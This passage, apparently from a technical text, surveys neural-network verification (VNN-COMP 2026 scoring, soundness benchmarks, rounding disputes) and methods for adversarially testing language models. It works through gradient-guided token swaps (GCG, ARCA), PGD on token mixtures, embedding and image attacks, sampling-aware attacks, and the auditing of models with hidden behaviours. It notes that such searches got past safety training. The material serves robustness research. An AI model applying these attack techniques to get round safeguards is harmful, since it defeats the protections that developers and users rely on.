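The comparison shows how far attacks could scale, but it is less informative about verifiers in general. One verifier, Neurify, found all 33 violations on the car networks, all on the smaller network, which has 10,277 neurons. It ran out of memory on the larger one, which has 82,669. Another, ERAN, can only prove that rules hold, so it could not have found a violation on any network. The verifiers failed on DroNet because they could not process the shortcuts between its layers.

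Each of the ten violations on DroNet refutes its rule but does not show that the drone could make the same mistake in flight. The rules apply to every possible arrangement of 40,000 pixels, including patterns that no camera would record. An engineer would need a narrower set of images to test for mistakes in flight.

### Attack first, then bounds, then branching

A verifier that starts with branch and bound may take minutes on a specification that PGD could refute in seconds, so many tools try the fastest methods first. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier by Konstantin Kaulen with just two stages. SuperSimple first searches for a violation with PGD. If it finds none, it calculates bounds on the output and reports that the specification holds if the bounds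 rule out a violation. If they don't, it gives no answer, whereas more powerful tools continue with branch and bound.

The two-input example shows what each stage contributes. Let c be 1.2, so that the lowest margin in the box is 0.2 and there is no violation. PGD finds nothing, which proves nothing. For a first bound, replace the ReLU with zero. A ReLU is never below zero, so

m ≥ 1.2 − d₁ − 0.5d₂ ≥ −0.3

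A bound of −0.3 leaves the question open. But a ReLU with input s is also never below s multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Choosing 1/6 gives

m ≥ 1.2 − d₁ − 0.5d₂ + 0.5(d₁ + d₂ − 1) = 0.7 − 0.5d₁ ≥ 0.2

This is above zero everywhere in the box, so it proves the specification. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, and the program can use gradient ascent to find the slope that gives the highest bound. This technique is called α-CROWN, after the symbol for the slope. Here the gradient search helps prove the specification, and bad gradient steps can make the bound weaker but not false.

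With c = 0.9, the same slope gives a bound of −0.1, which is inconclusive. PGD from (0, 0) has also failed, so SuperSimple could not settle the case unless PGD succeeded from another starting point. A tool with a third stage splits the ReLU and finds the violation at (1, 0).

The networks that are difficult to attack also differ from those that are difficult to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive, which gives a verifier more cases to consider. The problem barely changes for PGD, because the function's gradient stays the same wherever it exists.

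### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances from 24 benchmarks. The benchmark topics included image classification, aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and predicting when aircraft parts will wear out.

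A tool receives 10 points for correctly proving or refuting a specification, loses 150 for an incorrect answer, and gets 0 for no answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives small and large benchmarks equal weight.

The organisers usually do not know the correct answers in advance. If one tool reports that a specification holds and another reports that it is false, the second must provide an input that violates the specification, and the organisers run the network on that input. They cannot check a report that the specification holds as easily, because the tools do not have to submit their proofs.

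These results are from the main track:

| Tool | Place | Violations found | Specifications proved | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 |
| n2v | 8 | 1,045 | 632 | 1,677 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 355 | 204 | 559 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the instances. It computes bounds on a graphics processor and combines them with branch and bound. Vibecheck uses similar methods, and its team built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

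SuperSimple solved 46% of the instances without a graphics processor. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. PGD and similar attacks therefore find most of the known violations in this competition, and the more elaborate methods mainly add proofs. However, the totals give a lot of weight to one benchmark. About a third of all instances test whether a small network correctly classifies sentences, and these have only 30 input numbers.

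#### How many specifications were false

Violations made up 37% of the instances that α,β-CROWN solved. It left 209 unsolved, so if its answers are right, the share for the whole track is between 35% and 41%.

This share depends on how the designers chose the instances and is not an estimate for networks in general. For a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, they ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, then removed the images on which it succeeded and those that simple bounds could prove safe. In another benchmark, they kept some images with known adversarial examples, around 18% of the benchmark, to catch tools that wrongly claim a proof.

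#### What remains undecided

Some questions are still too hard for the best tools. Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. It gave no answer for 5% of them overall. Two of the networks classify small colour photographs at ε = 2/255:

| Network | Proved robust | Undecided | Robust accuracy lies between |
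|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |

The standard network has higher proved accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust. A stronger attack might settle the comparison.

#### Specifications about several runs

The competition's older specification format, VNN-LIB 1.0, could describe only one run of one network. To test something like the loan rule, users first had to join two copies of the network by hand. Specifications in version 2.0, released in 2026, can refer to several networks or to several runs of the same one.

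Four benchmarks in the competition's secondary track exist only in this format. Two of them use ACAS Xu networks and have 50 instances each. Judging by their names, *isomorphic_acasxu* compares networks that should behave alike, and *monotonic_acasxu* tests whether an output moves in the right direction when an input changes. α,β-CROWN scored highest on all six benchmarks in this track.

### When a counterexample is open to dispute

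One can check a violation by running the network on the input, but the result may depend on which program runs the network. Computers round after every operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that add up a layer's inputs in different orders can thus calculate slightly different margins. If one calculates −0.00002 and the other 0.00001, the input counts as a violation in only one of them.

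Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting violations that met the constraints within a small tolerance. But a tolerance on the input allows counterexamples from outside the range that the specification covers. Suppose the network returns its input unchanged, and the specification requires an output of at most 1 for every input between 0 and 1. The network satisfies this specification, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit the input 1.00005 as a violation. The organisers could then have accepted both a proof of the specification and a counterexample to it.

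In 2026 they removed the tolerance on inputs. They run every submitted input with a fixed version of the same software, on an ordinary processor, and sort the results as follows:

| Input | Output in the reference run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the allowed set | Breaks the specification exactly | Full points, and tools that claimed a proof lose points |
| Inside the allowed set | Falls short of breaking it by at most 0.0001 | Full points, but no penalty for tools that claimed a proof |
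| Outside the set, or output further off | Does not count | The claim is incorrect |

Two tools can still give opposite answers and both receive points if the violation is in the middle row. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference run also rounds its results. Using the same software each time makes the decision repeatable, but it doesn't show what the network would do in exact arithmetic.

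Many verifiers prove properties of a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but deployed networks round their numbers. If a proof leaves a margin of only 0.00001, rounding could still produce a wrong output. Some tools account for this. PyRAT, for example, tracks rounding when it runs on a CPU.

Software bugs can do more harm than rounding errors. The tool Agate submitted invalid counterexamples because of a bug its developer introduced at the last minute. The organisers counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and Agate's final score was zero. This is another reason to run the original network on every counterexample before reporting it.

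### Planted violations and wrong proofs

Running the network on a counterexample shows whether it is valid, but a wrong proof may go unnoticed because the organisers can penalise it only if another tool finds a violation. If attacks tend to miss the violation, every tool may wrongly report that the specification holds.

Such mistakes are hard to detect. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, improves the most promising ones, and reports that a specification holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer openly states that this is not a proof. Under the scoring rules, guessing "holds" gains points on average if the guess is right more than 94% of the time. SobolBox reported 204 specifications as holding, and the organisers counted only two incorrect results for it. There may be more, because they could count a wrong "holds" only where some tool had found a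 violation.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench to expose such errors. It has two networks and 60 instances, some with planted violations that are hard for PGD to find. A verifier that claims a proof on an instance with a planted violation must have a mistake, even if no attack can find the violation.

Edoardo Manino's benchmark SAT ReLU also has known answers, but they come from logic. He generated 50 formulas that have a solution, meaning a combination of true and false values that satisfies the formula, and 50 that have none. He built a network for each formula. One output reaches 1 if the inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false, satisfy the formula. A second output is positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1, which prevents a search from succeeding with values in between. The network therefore has a violation only if the formula has a solution.

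An error from 2024 shows why such tests are useful. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the verifier Marabou gave unreliable answers on vision transformers. Marabou passed these problems to a commercial optimiser, which could report that no violation existed where the researchers expected one. The α,β-CROWN team found the fault. The competition's instances were poorly suited to revealing it because the designers had removed most of the images on which PGD succeeded, which also removed most of the violations that could have contradicted a wrong proof.

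In 2026 a planted violation still counted against a tool only if another tool found it. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using the known answers directly. In the longer term, they aim to require tools to submit their proofs as well as their counterexamples, so that a separate program could reject a faulty proof without first finding a violation.

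## Testing the behaviour of language models, 2023 to 2026

The verifiers at VNN-COMP work on specifications written as formulas, but many rules for a chatbot have no formula. Suppose a company wants its assistant to answer every French question in French. The set S contains all French questions up to some length, and the condition φ is that the answer is in French. Most people can check φ at a glance, but no simple inequality between the model's logits expresses it.

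The search is also harder with text because PGD cannot change a token by a small amount, as Wang and colleagues found with translation models. Chatbots usually sample their answers, so the same question may get an answer in French one time and English the next.

### Substitutes for the requirement

A gradient search needs a number to improve. Testers often use the probability that the model begins its answer with a chosen text that would break the rule, such as "The answer is", and search for a prompt that raises it. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, which the model can calculate in a single run. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) used short beginnings of this kind because judging a complete answer would require running the model once for every token and backpropagating through all the runs. The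 paper found that a model that starts in the unwanted way usually continues that way.

Testers can also check the answer for certain words, or have a grader score it. A grader is a second model, for example one that recognises languages. Each substitute makes its own mistakes:

| Substitute for "the answer is not in French" | What it can wrongly count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The answer begins with "The answer is" | An answer that quotes this phrase and continues in French | An English answer that begins differently |
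| The answer contains a word from an English list | A French explanation of an English word | An answer in Spanish |
| A grader gives the answer a low score for French | A meaningless string of letters | An English answer full of French names |

Carlini and colleagues counted an output as a violation if it contained a chosen offensive word, even though in a few cases the model then took the word back, for example by adding that it was joking. A search may fail because of how its target text is worded, even though the model would break the rule in its own words. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that the usual target texts follow a rigid pattern that many newer models rarely produce.

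A grader accepts any wording, but the search can exploit its errors. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, tried neural classifiers as graders and got outputs that fooled the classifier without showing the target behaviour. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes a similar search on reward models, the graders that developers use to train chatbots. Many of the highest-scoring answers were ungrammatical. A person therefore has to read whatever the search finds and compare it with the original rule.

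### Ranking token swaps by gradient

Although tokens are discrete, their embeddings are lists of numbers, so a program can calculate the gradient g of the loss with respect to the embedding at any position. Replacing token u with token v then changes the loss by approximately

g · (embedding of v − embedding of u)

One backward pass gives g, and a matrix multiplication gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is rough, because two embeddings can be far apart and the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current one. The search therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist:

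1. Calculate the gradient at a position that the search may change.
2. Rank all possible replacements by their estimated effect.
3. Run the model with each of the highest-ranked replacements and measure the real loss.
4. Keep the best one and continue from the new prompt.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current word is "ville" at (0.5, 0.2), and the gradient is (2, −1). The last column gives invented results for the three shortlisted words.

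| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| pont | (−0.3, 0.1) | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| port | (0.1, 0.6) | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| gare | (0.4, 0.9) | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| lieu | (0.9, 0.3) | +0.7 | not tested |

The top-ranked candidate, "pont", would make the loss worse, so the search has to test the shortlist to find "gare". The best-known search that tests a shortlist in this way is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023.

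Very short texts can be searched without a gradient. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a program can find the exact worst one-token text by running the model on all 50,000. Two-token texts would require 2.5 billion runs, and three-token texts 125 trillion. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* therefore uses exhaustive search for single tokens and a modified GCG for longer answers.

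Token swaps have no natural radius ε, so testers have to define the allowed set another way. They may let the search change only part of the prompt, or require the prompt to resemble ordinary text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a rule based on how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is. The rule excludes a prompt if the pairs in any stretch of eight tokens are too rare overall, with a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary prompts meet. This removes much of the gibberish that token swaps tend to produce, but text that passes can still make no sense.

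### Searching for a prompt and an output together

A fixed target text limits the search to one violation. Jones and colleagues instead let the search change both the prompt and the output. They audited the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which continue a text rather than answer questions. They looked for a prompt x and an output o that together meet a stated condition, such as x being in French and o in English. The model must also produce o from x when it always picks the most probable token.

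That last requirement has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with the probability of the output:

maximise over x and o: φ(x, o) + λ · log P(o | x)

Here φ is a score for the stated condition rather than a true-or-false test, and λ sets how much weight the output's probability gets. If P(o | x) is above 0.5, each token in o must have a probability above 0.5, so the model is certain to pick it. Below 0.5, P(o | x) alone doesn't determine whether the model will write o. The model will write two tokens with a probability of 0.4 each if no rival exceeds 0.3, although their product is only 0.16. Tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45 have a higher product, 0.405, but the model will not write the second one if a rival has 0.55. The search therefore runs the model and stops only when its actual output matches o and the score is high enough.

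Jones and colleagues' algorithm, ARCA, uses gradient-ranked swaps with two changes. First, it calculates exactly how probable each candidate output token is after the earlier tokens, which takes one run of the model per position. The gradient leaves this out because it only shows how a token affects the probability of later tokens, so the gradient of log P(o | x) is zero at the last token. Second, ARCA averages the gradients at several random tokens instead of using the gradient at the current one, which gives a better estimate for distant embeddings.

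The algorithm was tested by searching for prompts that the models complete with the names of the 100 US senators. AutoPrompt, an older method, also ranks token swaps, but it uses a single gradient, taken at the current token.

| Model | Tokens allowed in the prompt | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | Lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | Any | 58% | 50% |
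| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

A third method, GBDA, which adjusts mixtures of tokens with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, never exceeded 5%. Some of the prompts revealed factual errors. For example, GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas.

#### Prompts that change language

For the language condition, Jones and colleagues scored each token separately with a language classifier and summed the logarithms of the scores. ARCA found French and German prompts that the models continued in English, while AutoPrompt found none. For example, GPT-2 continued the French prompt "lieu latitude faire" with "to the people".

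This pair meets the condition as the program measures it, but it is weak evidence that the model switches languages. "Lieu" and "latitude" are also English words, and the prompt is not a French sentence. Scoring tokens one at a time avoids the errors that a neural grader makes on whole texts, but it does not show whether the tokens form a sentence in either language. The company with the French rule would need to restrict S to questions that a French speaker might ask.

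Jones and colleagues made some prompts more natural by adding a term to φ that rewards text to which the model assigns high probability, and by keeping the prompts' first words constant. They state that their method cannot certify that a failure is absent, and that some failures cannot be described by a single prompt and output.

### PGD on mixtures of tokens

PGD can also work on text directly if the search can use mixtures of tokens. A token can be written as a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with 1 in its own entry and 0 in the others. Allowing mixtures relaxes this to any list of nonnegative entries that add up to 1. These lists form the probability simplex, which for a vocabulary of three tokens is a triangle with a real token at each corner.

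GBDA and the translation attack of Wang and colleagues adjust scores freely and turn them into such mixtures with a softmax. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024), Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues instead take gradient steps on the mixture's entries and project the result back onto the simplex. The projection subtracts the same number from every entry and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the remaining entries add up to 1.

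Suppose the vocabulary consists of "ville", "port" and "gare", and the current mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The gradient of the loss is (−4, −1, 3), and the step size is 0.1.

1. The gradient step gives (0.9, 0.4, −0.1), which adds up to 1.2.
2. Subtracting 0.067 from each entry would bring the sum to 1 but leave "gare" at −0.167, so "gare" must be zero.
3. The other two entries add up to 1.3. Subtracting 0.15 from each gives (0.75, 0.25, 0), which is the projection.

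Setting the negative entry to zero and dividing by the sum would give (0.69, 0.31, 0). This is also in the simplex but slightly farther from the point the gradient step reached.

This projection removes tokens altogether by giving them a weight of exactly zero, which a softmax never does. In one example, on a model with a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, the search narrowed the choice to about ten tokens per position.

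The result is still a mixture, which no user can type. Geisler and colleagues therefore use the Gini index to limit how mixed it can be. The index is 1 minus the sum of the squared entries, so it is zero for a real token and 0.375 for (0.75, 0.25, 0). If the limit is 0.2, a second projection moves this mixture away from the even split (0.5, 0.5, 0) until it reaches (0.89, 0.11, 0).

After every step, the program takes the token with the largest entry at each position (here, "ville"), runs the model on this real text, and saves the best text so far. The final result is therefore always a prompt the program has tested, unlike in the translation attack.

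#### How much faster it is

Geisler and colleagues report that their method, PGD, matches GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the time. On Vicuna, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, PGD made 28.2 updates per second and GCG made 0.3. Each GCG update tests up to 256 swaps, so update counts alone are not a fair comparison. The researchers also ran PGD on 25 prompts at once and divided the time among them, and they had tuned it on half of the test prompts.

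The projection onto the simplex seems to matter most. Allowing the prompt's length to vary and limiting the Gini index lowered the average cross-entropy of the target text from 0.092 (standard error 0.014) to 0.078 (standard error 0.009), a difference that could be due to chance.

### Perturbing embeddings and activations

The search is much easier if it never has to return to real tokens, as Wang and colleagues had already seen with their translation model. An embedding attack leaves the model's weights unchanged and moves the prompt's embeddings to any values that lower the loss.

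A failure found this way may not correspond to any prompt. A model might have 50,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,000 numbers, so the tokens occupy only 50,000 points in a 4,000-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space belongs to no token. An embedding that makes the assistant answer a French question in English therefore does not refute the company's rule, which covers only questions that someone can type. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) adds that such perturbations do not transfer directly to other models, because each model has its own embedding space.

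Testers of open-weight models still have a good reason to use embedding attacks. Anyone who downloads the weights can feed embeddings straight into the network, so the allowed set for these users includes embeddings. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) also uses embedding attacks to check whether a model has kept information that its developers tried to make it forget. It sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, because it aims for the worst possible output. The lack of a limit makes positive results harder to interpret. Twenty free embeddings of 4,000 numbers each contain 80,000 numbers, which could be enough to supply the information instead of extracting it from the model.

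A failed embedding attack can also be evidence that the model follows the rule. Every real prompt of a given length is a point in embedding space, so a proof that no embedding breaks the rule would cover all prompts of that length. A failed search is not a proof, but it is stronger evidence when it searches continuous values, where gradients work well, than when it searches token swaps.

#### Latent adversarial training

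The same method works deeper inside the network. A program can add a perturbation δ to the activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Latent adversarial training uses this to make a model more robust. Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer for prompt x, and let r be the rest of the network:

minimise over θ: the average over x of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(r(h(x) + δ), desired answer) ]

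This is the saddle-point problem that Mądry and colleagues used for images, but with the perturbation applied to a hidden layer instead of the input. For the French rule, the inner step searches for a small change to the activations that makes an English answer more likely. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model still answers in French despite that change.

Developers can train a model to resist changes to its activations without knowing which prompt would cause the failure. A prompt can affect the answer only through the activations, so this training may also protect against prompts that no search has found. It also avoids the slow search over tokens. However, some of the perturbed activations cannot result from any prompt, and resisting them may make the model less useful without making it safer. The radius ε is also hard to choose, because people cannot tell from a list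 of activations whether its meaning has changed, as they can with a picture.

### Test cases with known solutions

A search for a prompt that produces a given output can fail because no such prompt exists or because the search is too weak to find it. Jones and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by counting only outputs for which at least one run of any method had found a prompt. On GPT-2, with three-token target outputs, ARCA succeeded in 58% of these runs, AutoPrompt in 29% and GBDA in 4%. But this measure can overstate how well a search works, because it excludes every output that all the methods missed, including any that some prompt would have produced.

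Carlini and colleagues removed this uncertainty by building test cases with known solutions, much as SoundnessBench later did for verifiers. They worked backwards from what GPT-2 could produce:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, up to a million, and record what the model writes next.
3. Keep the text if the model nearly always continues in the same way but occasionally does not.
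4. Make the rarest continuation the target.

After "Barack", the model almost always writes "Obama". But if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model is likely to write a closing bracket instead. In the test, a search looks for any text that produces the bracket when placed before "Barack". At least one solution exists, because the researchers have already found it.

The targets had a probability of about one in a million, and the searches could change between 2 and 20 tokens, depending on the case. In further runs, the searches could use up to ten times as many tokens as the known solution.

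| Tokens the search could use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

A solution exists for every case in this table, so each failure is a failure of the search. Since ARCA misses most solutions even when they are certain to exist, a tester who runs it on another model and finds nothing has learned little. The results do not show whether GPT-2 is safe or robust; a closing bracket after "Barack", for example, is not a mistake.

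The pass rates may differ for other requirements. Brute force can only build test cases whose solutions it can find, and the gradient may guide a search less well towards the rarest continuation of a random text than towards an ordinary failure. Carlini and colleagues also noted that both methods were designed for easier tasks, in which the search controls the text immediately before the output. They recommended these tests as a minimum for new searches and conjectured that better searches would succeed against chatbots. Later searches, beginning with GCG, got past the safety training of many models.

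*AuditBench* (2026) tests whole audits on models whose hidden behaviours the researchers already know. An investigator, itself a language model, has to discover these behaviours. Some of the tools it can use change the target model's activations to steer it towards revealing the behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each target model and set of tools. As with the GPT-2 cases, a missed behaviour counts against the method, because the researchers know the behaviour is there.

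### Images given to language models

Many language models also accept pictures. A vision network turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes much like token embeddings. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so PGD can adjust them using gradients computed back from the language model's output. This gives an attacker some of the freedom of an embedding attack through an input that any user can supply.

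Carlini and colleagues tested this on open models that could describe and discuss images. They started from random noise and ran up to 500 steps of PGD, with practically no limit on ε, to make the model begin its answer with a chosen phrase. PGD succeeded every time:

| Model | Success rate | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| Mini GPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 |
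| Mini GPT-4, trained on human feedback | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with colour values from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 3.91 is about 0.01 per colour value. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the mean distances they list differ by a factor of only 2.9 to 4.5.

The image and text results differ sharply, but the two experiments used different models and different targets, so they are not directly comparable. The image results do show that these models violate a requirement, because each picture is a valid input. They also make it more plausible that the earlier text searches failed because they were weak, but they do not prove it, since an image can produce vectors that no text can.

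#### A later test with a doubtful result

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) tested whether PGD could make two newer models give wrong answers to questions about photographs. They used 500 questions and 5 to 30 steps, with more steps at larger radii.

| L∞ radius | LLaVA-1.5 (13B): correct answers | Llama 3.2 Vision: correct answers |
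|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama lost less accuracy, particularly at large radii, but the figures are more likely to reflect a weak attack. Llama's measured accuracy rose from 33.0% to 37.4% as the radius grew, which true robust accuracy cannot do. Some of this increase may be chance, as the margin of error is 3 to 4 points. At a radius of 128/255, PGD could also turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, yet LLaVA still answered two thirds of the questions correctly. Some answers are easy to guess from the question alone, but two thirds seems too many to explain this way.

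The scoring may have hidden some failures because it accepts any answer that is part of a reference answer, so "no" would count as correct if the reference were "snow". Llama's accuracy without an attack was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own set-up. They describe earlier work by Luke Bailey and colleagues in which PGD made a LLaVA model write exact messages chosen in advance, with a success rate above 80%. The small drops in the table are therefore poor evidence that images can do little harm to these models.

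### When the model samples its answers

As with output length, a rule for a model that samples its answers has to limit a probability. The French rule might require that

P(the answer is not in French | x) ≤ 0.001 for every x in S

One English answer does not refute this version. If a search finds a question that seems to cause English answers, the tester can draw 1,000 new answers to it. The rule allows about one English answer on average, so ten would be strong evidence of a violation. If the rule held, the chance of getting ten or more would be about one in nine million. The answers must be new, because a search that tries thousands of questions will keep some that produced an English answer by luck.

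Many tests of language models avoid this complication by always picking the most probable token and judging a single answer, which can hide violations. If a model answers a question in English 2% of the time, that single answer may well be in French, but 50 randomly sampled answers have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one in English.

Beyer and colleagues treat the number of answers as part of the search, so a tester can divide a fixed amount of computation between improving the prompt and drawing more answers to it. In their tests on four open models, drawing many answers usually found more violations for the same computation than refining the prompt and judging only one answer. Judging more answers also changed the ranking of the models. One model looked more robust than another on a single answer but less robust on 50, because its failures were rare but sometimes severe.

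#### Losses that take sampling into account

A search that aims for a fixed target text doesn't count violations that the model would phrase differently. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed target with the average score that a grader gives to the model's sampled answers. The search estimates the gradient from several sampled answers, raising the probability of those with good scores and lowering the probability of the others.

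Suppose the grader gives 1 to an English answer and 0 to a French one, and the model's four sampled answers are one in English and three in French. The average score is 0.25. Each answer's weight is its score minus the average, so the English answer gets 0.75 and each French one gets −0.25. The search then moves towards the English answer, which the model itself produced. If all four answers are French, every weight is zero and the search has no direction. The method therefore adds a chosen answer to the samples, such as the usual target text. If that text is the only sample, the method reduces to the ordinary fixed-target loss.

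Beyer and colleagues tried a loss that needs neither a target nor a grader. It makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible, measured by the entropy of its probabilities. For example, a model that begins 97% of its answers with the same French word has low entropy, but if the search spreads the probability over many first words, some of them may lead to English. Because this loss does not aim at the violation, it looked worse than a fixed target when the researchers judged only one answer, but it was about as good on most models when they judged 50.

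### Gradients or another language model

A language model can also write the test prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes models trained to write prompts that elicit a given output, or one that meets a requirement stated in ordinary words. Their prompts tend to be fluent, whereas GCG often produces gibberish. If the requested output is "over the lazy dog", such a model might write the start of the well-known sentence about the fox, or an instruction to repeat the phrase. The second prompt is valid but uninteresting, and Jones and colleagues excluded such prompts by forbidding the prompt and the output to share tokens.

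Comparing these searches by their number of steps would be misleading, because some steps take more computation than others. Beyer and colleagues therefore counted arithmetic operations, following *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. In their set-up, one step of GCG took as much computation as drawing 92 answers of 256 tokens each. One step of PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, took as much as drawing 35 such answers. So 100 steps of GCG took about as much computation as 263 steps of PAIR. To include a trained investigator in the comparison, one would also have to decide how to count its training, which takes a lot of computation but serves many later searches.

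Of the five searches that Beyer and colleagues examined, only GCG consistently produced better prompts as it went on, and PAIR did so to a lesser extent. Much of the others' apparent progress came from having more attempts. This supports using gradients, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that randomly chosen token swaps did about as well as gradient-ranked ones on a Qwen model. The random version still tested each swap by running the model, so in such cases the improvement may come mostly from these tests rather than from the gradient. A tester can check this by running the same search with a random shortlist, which takes no more computation than the original.
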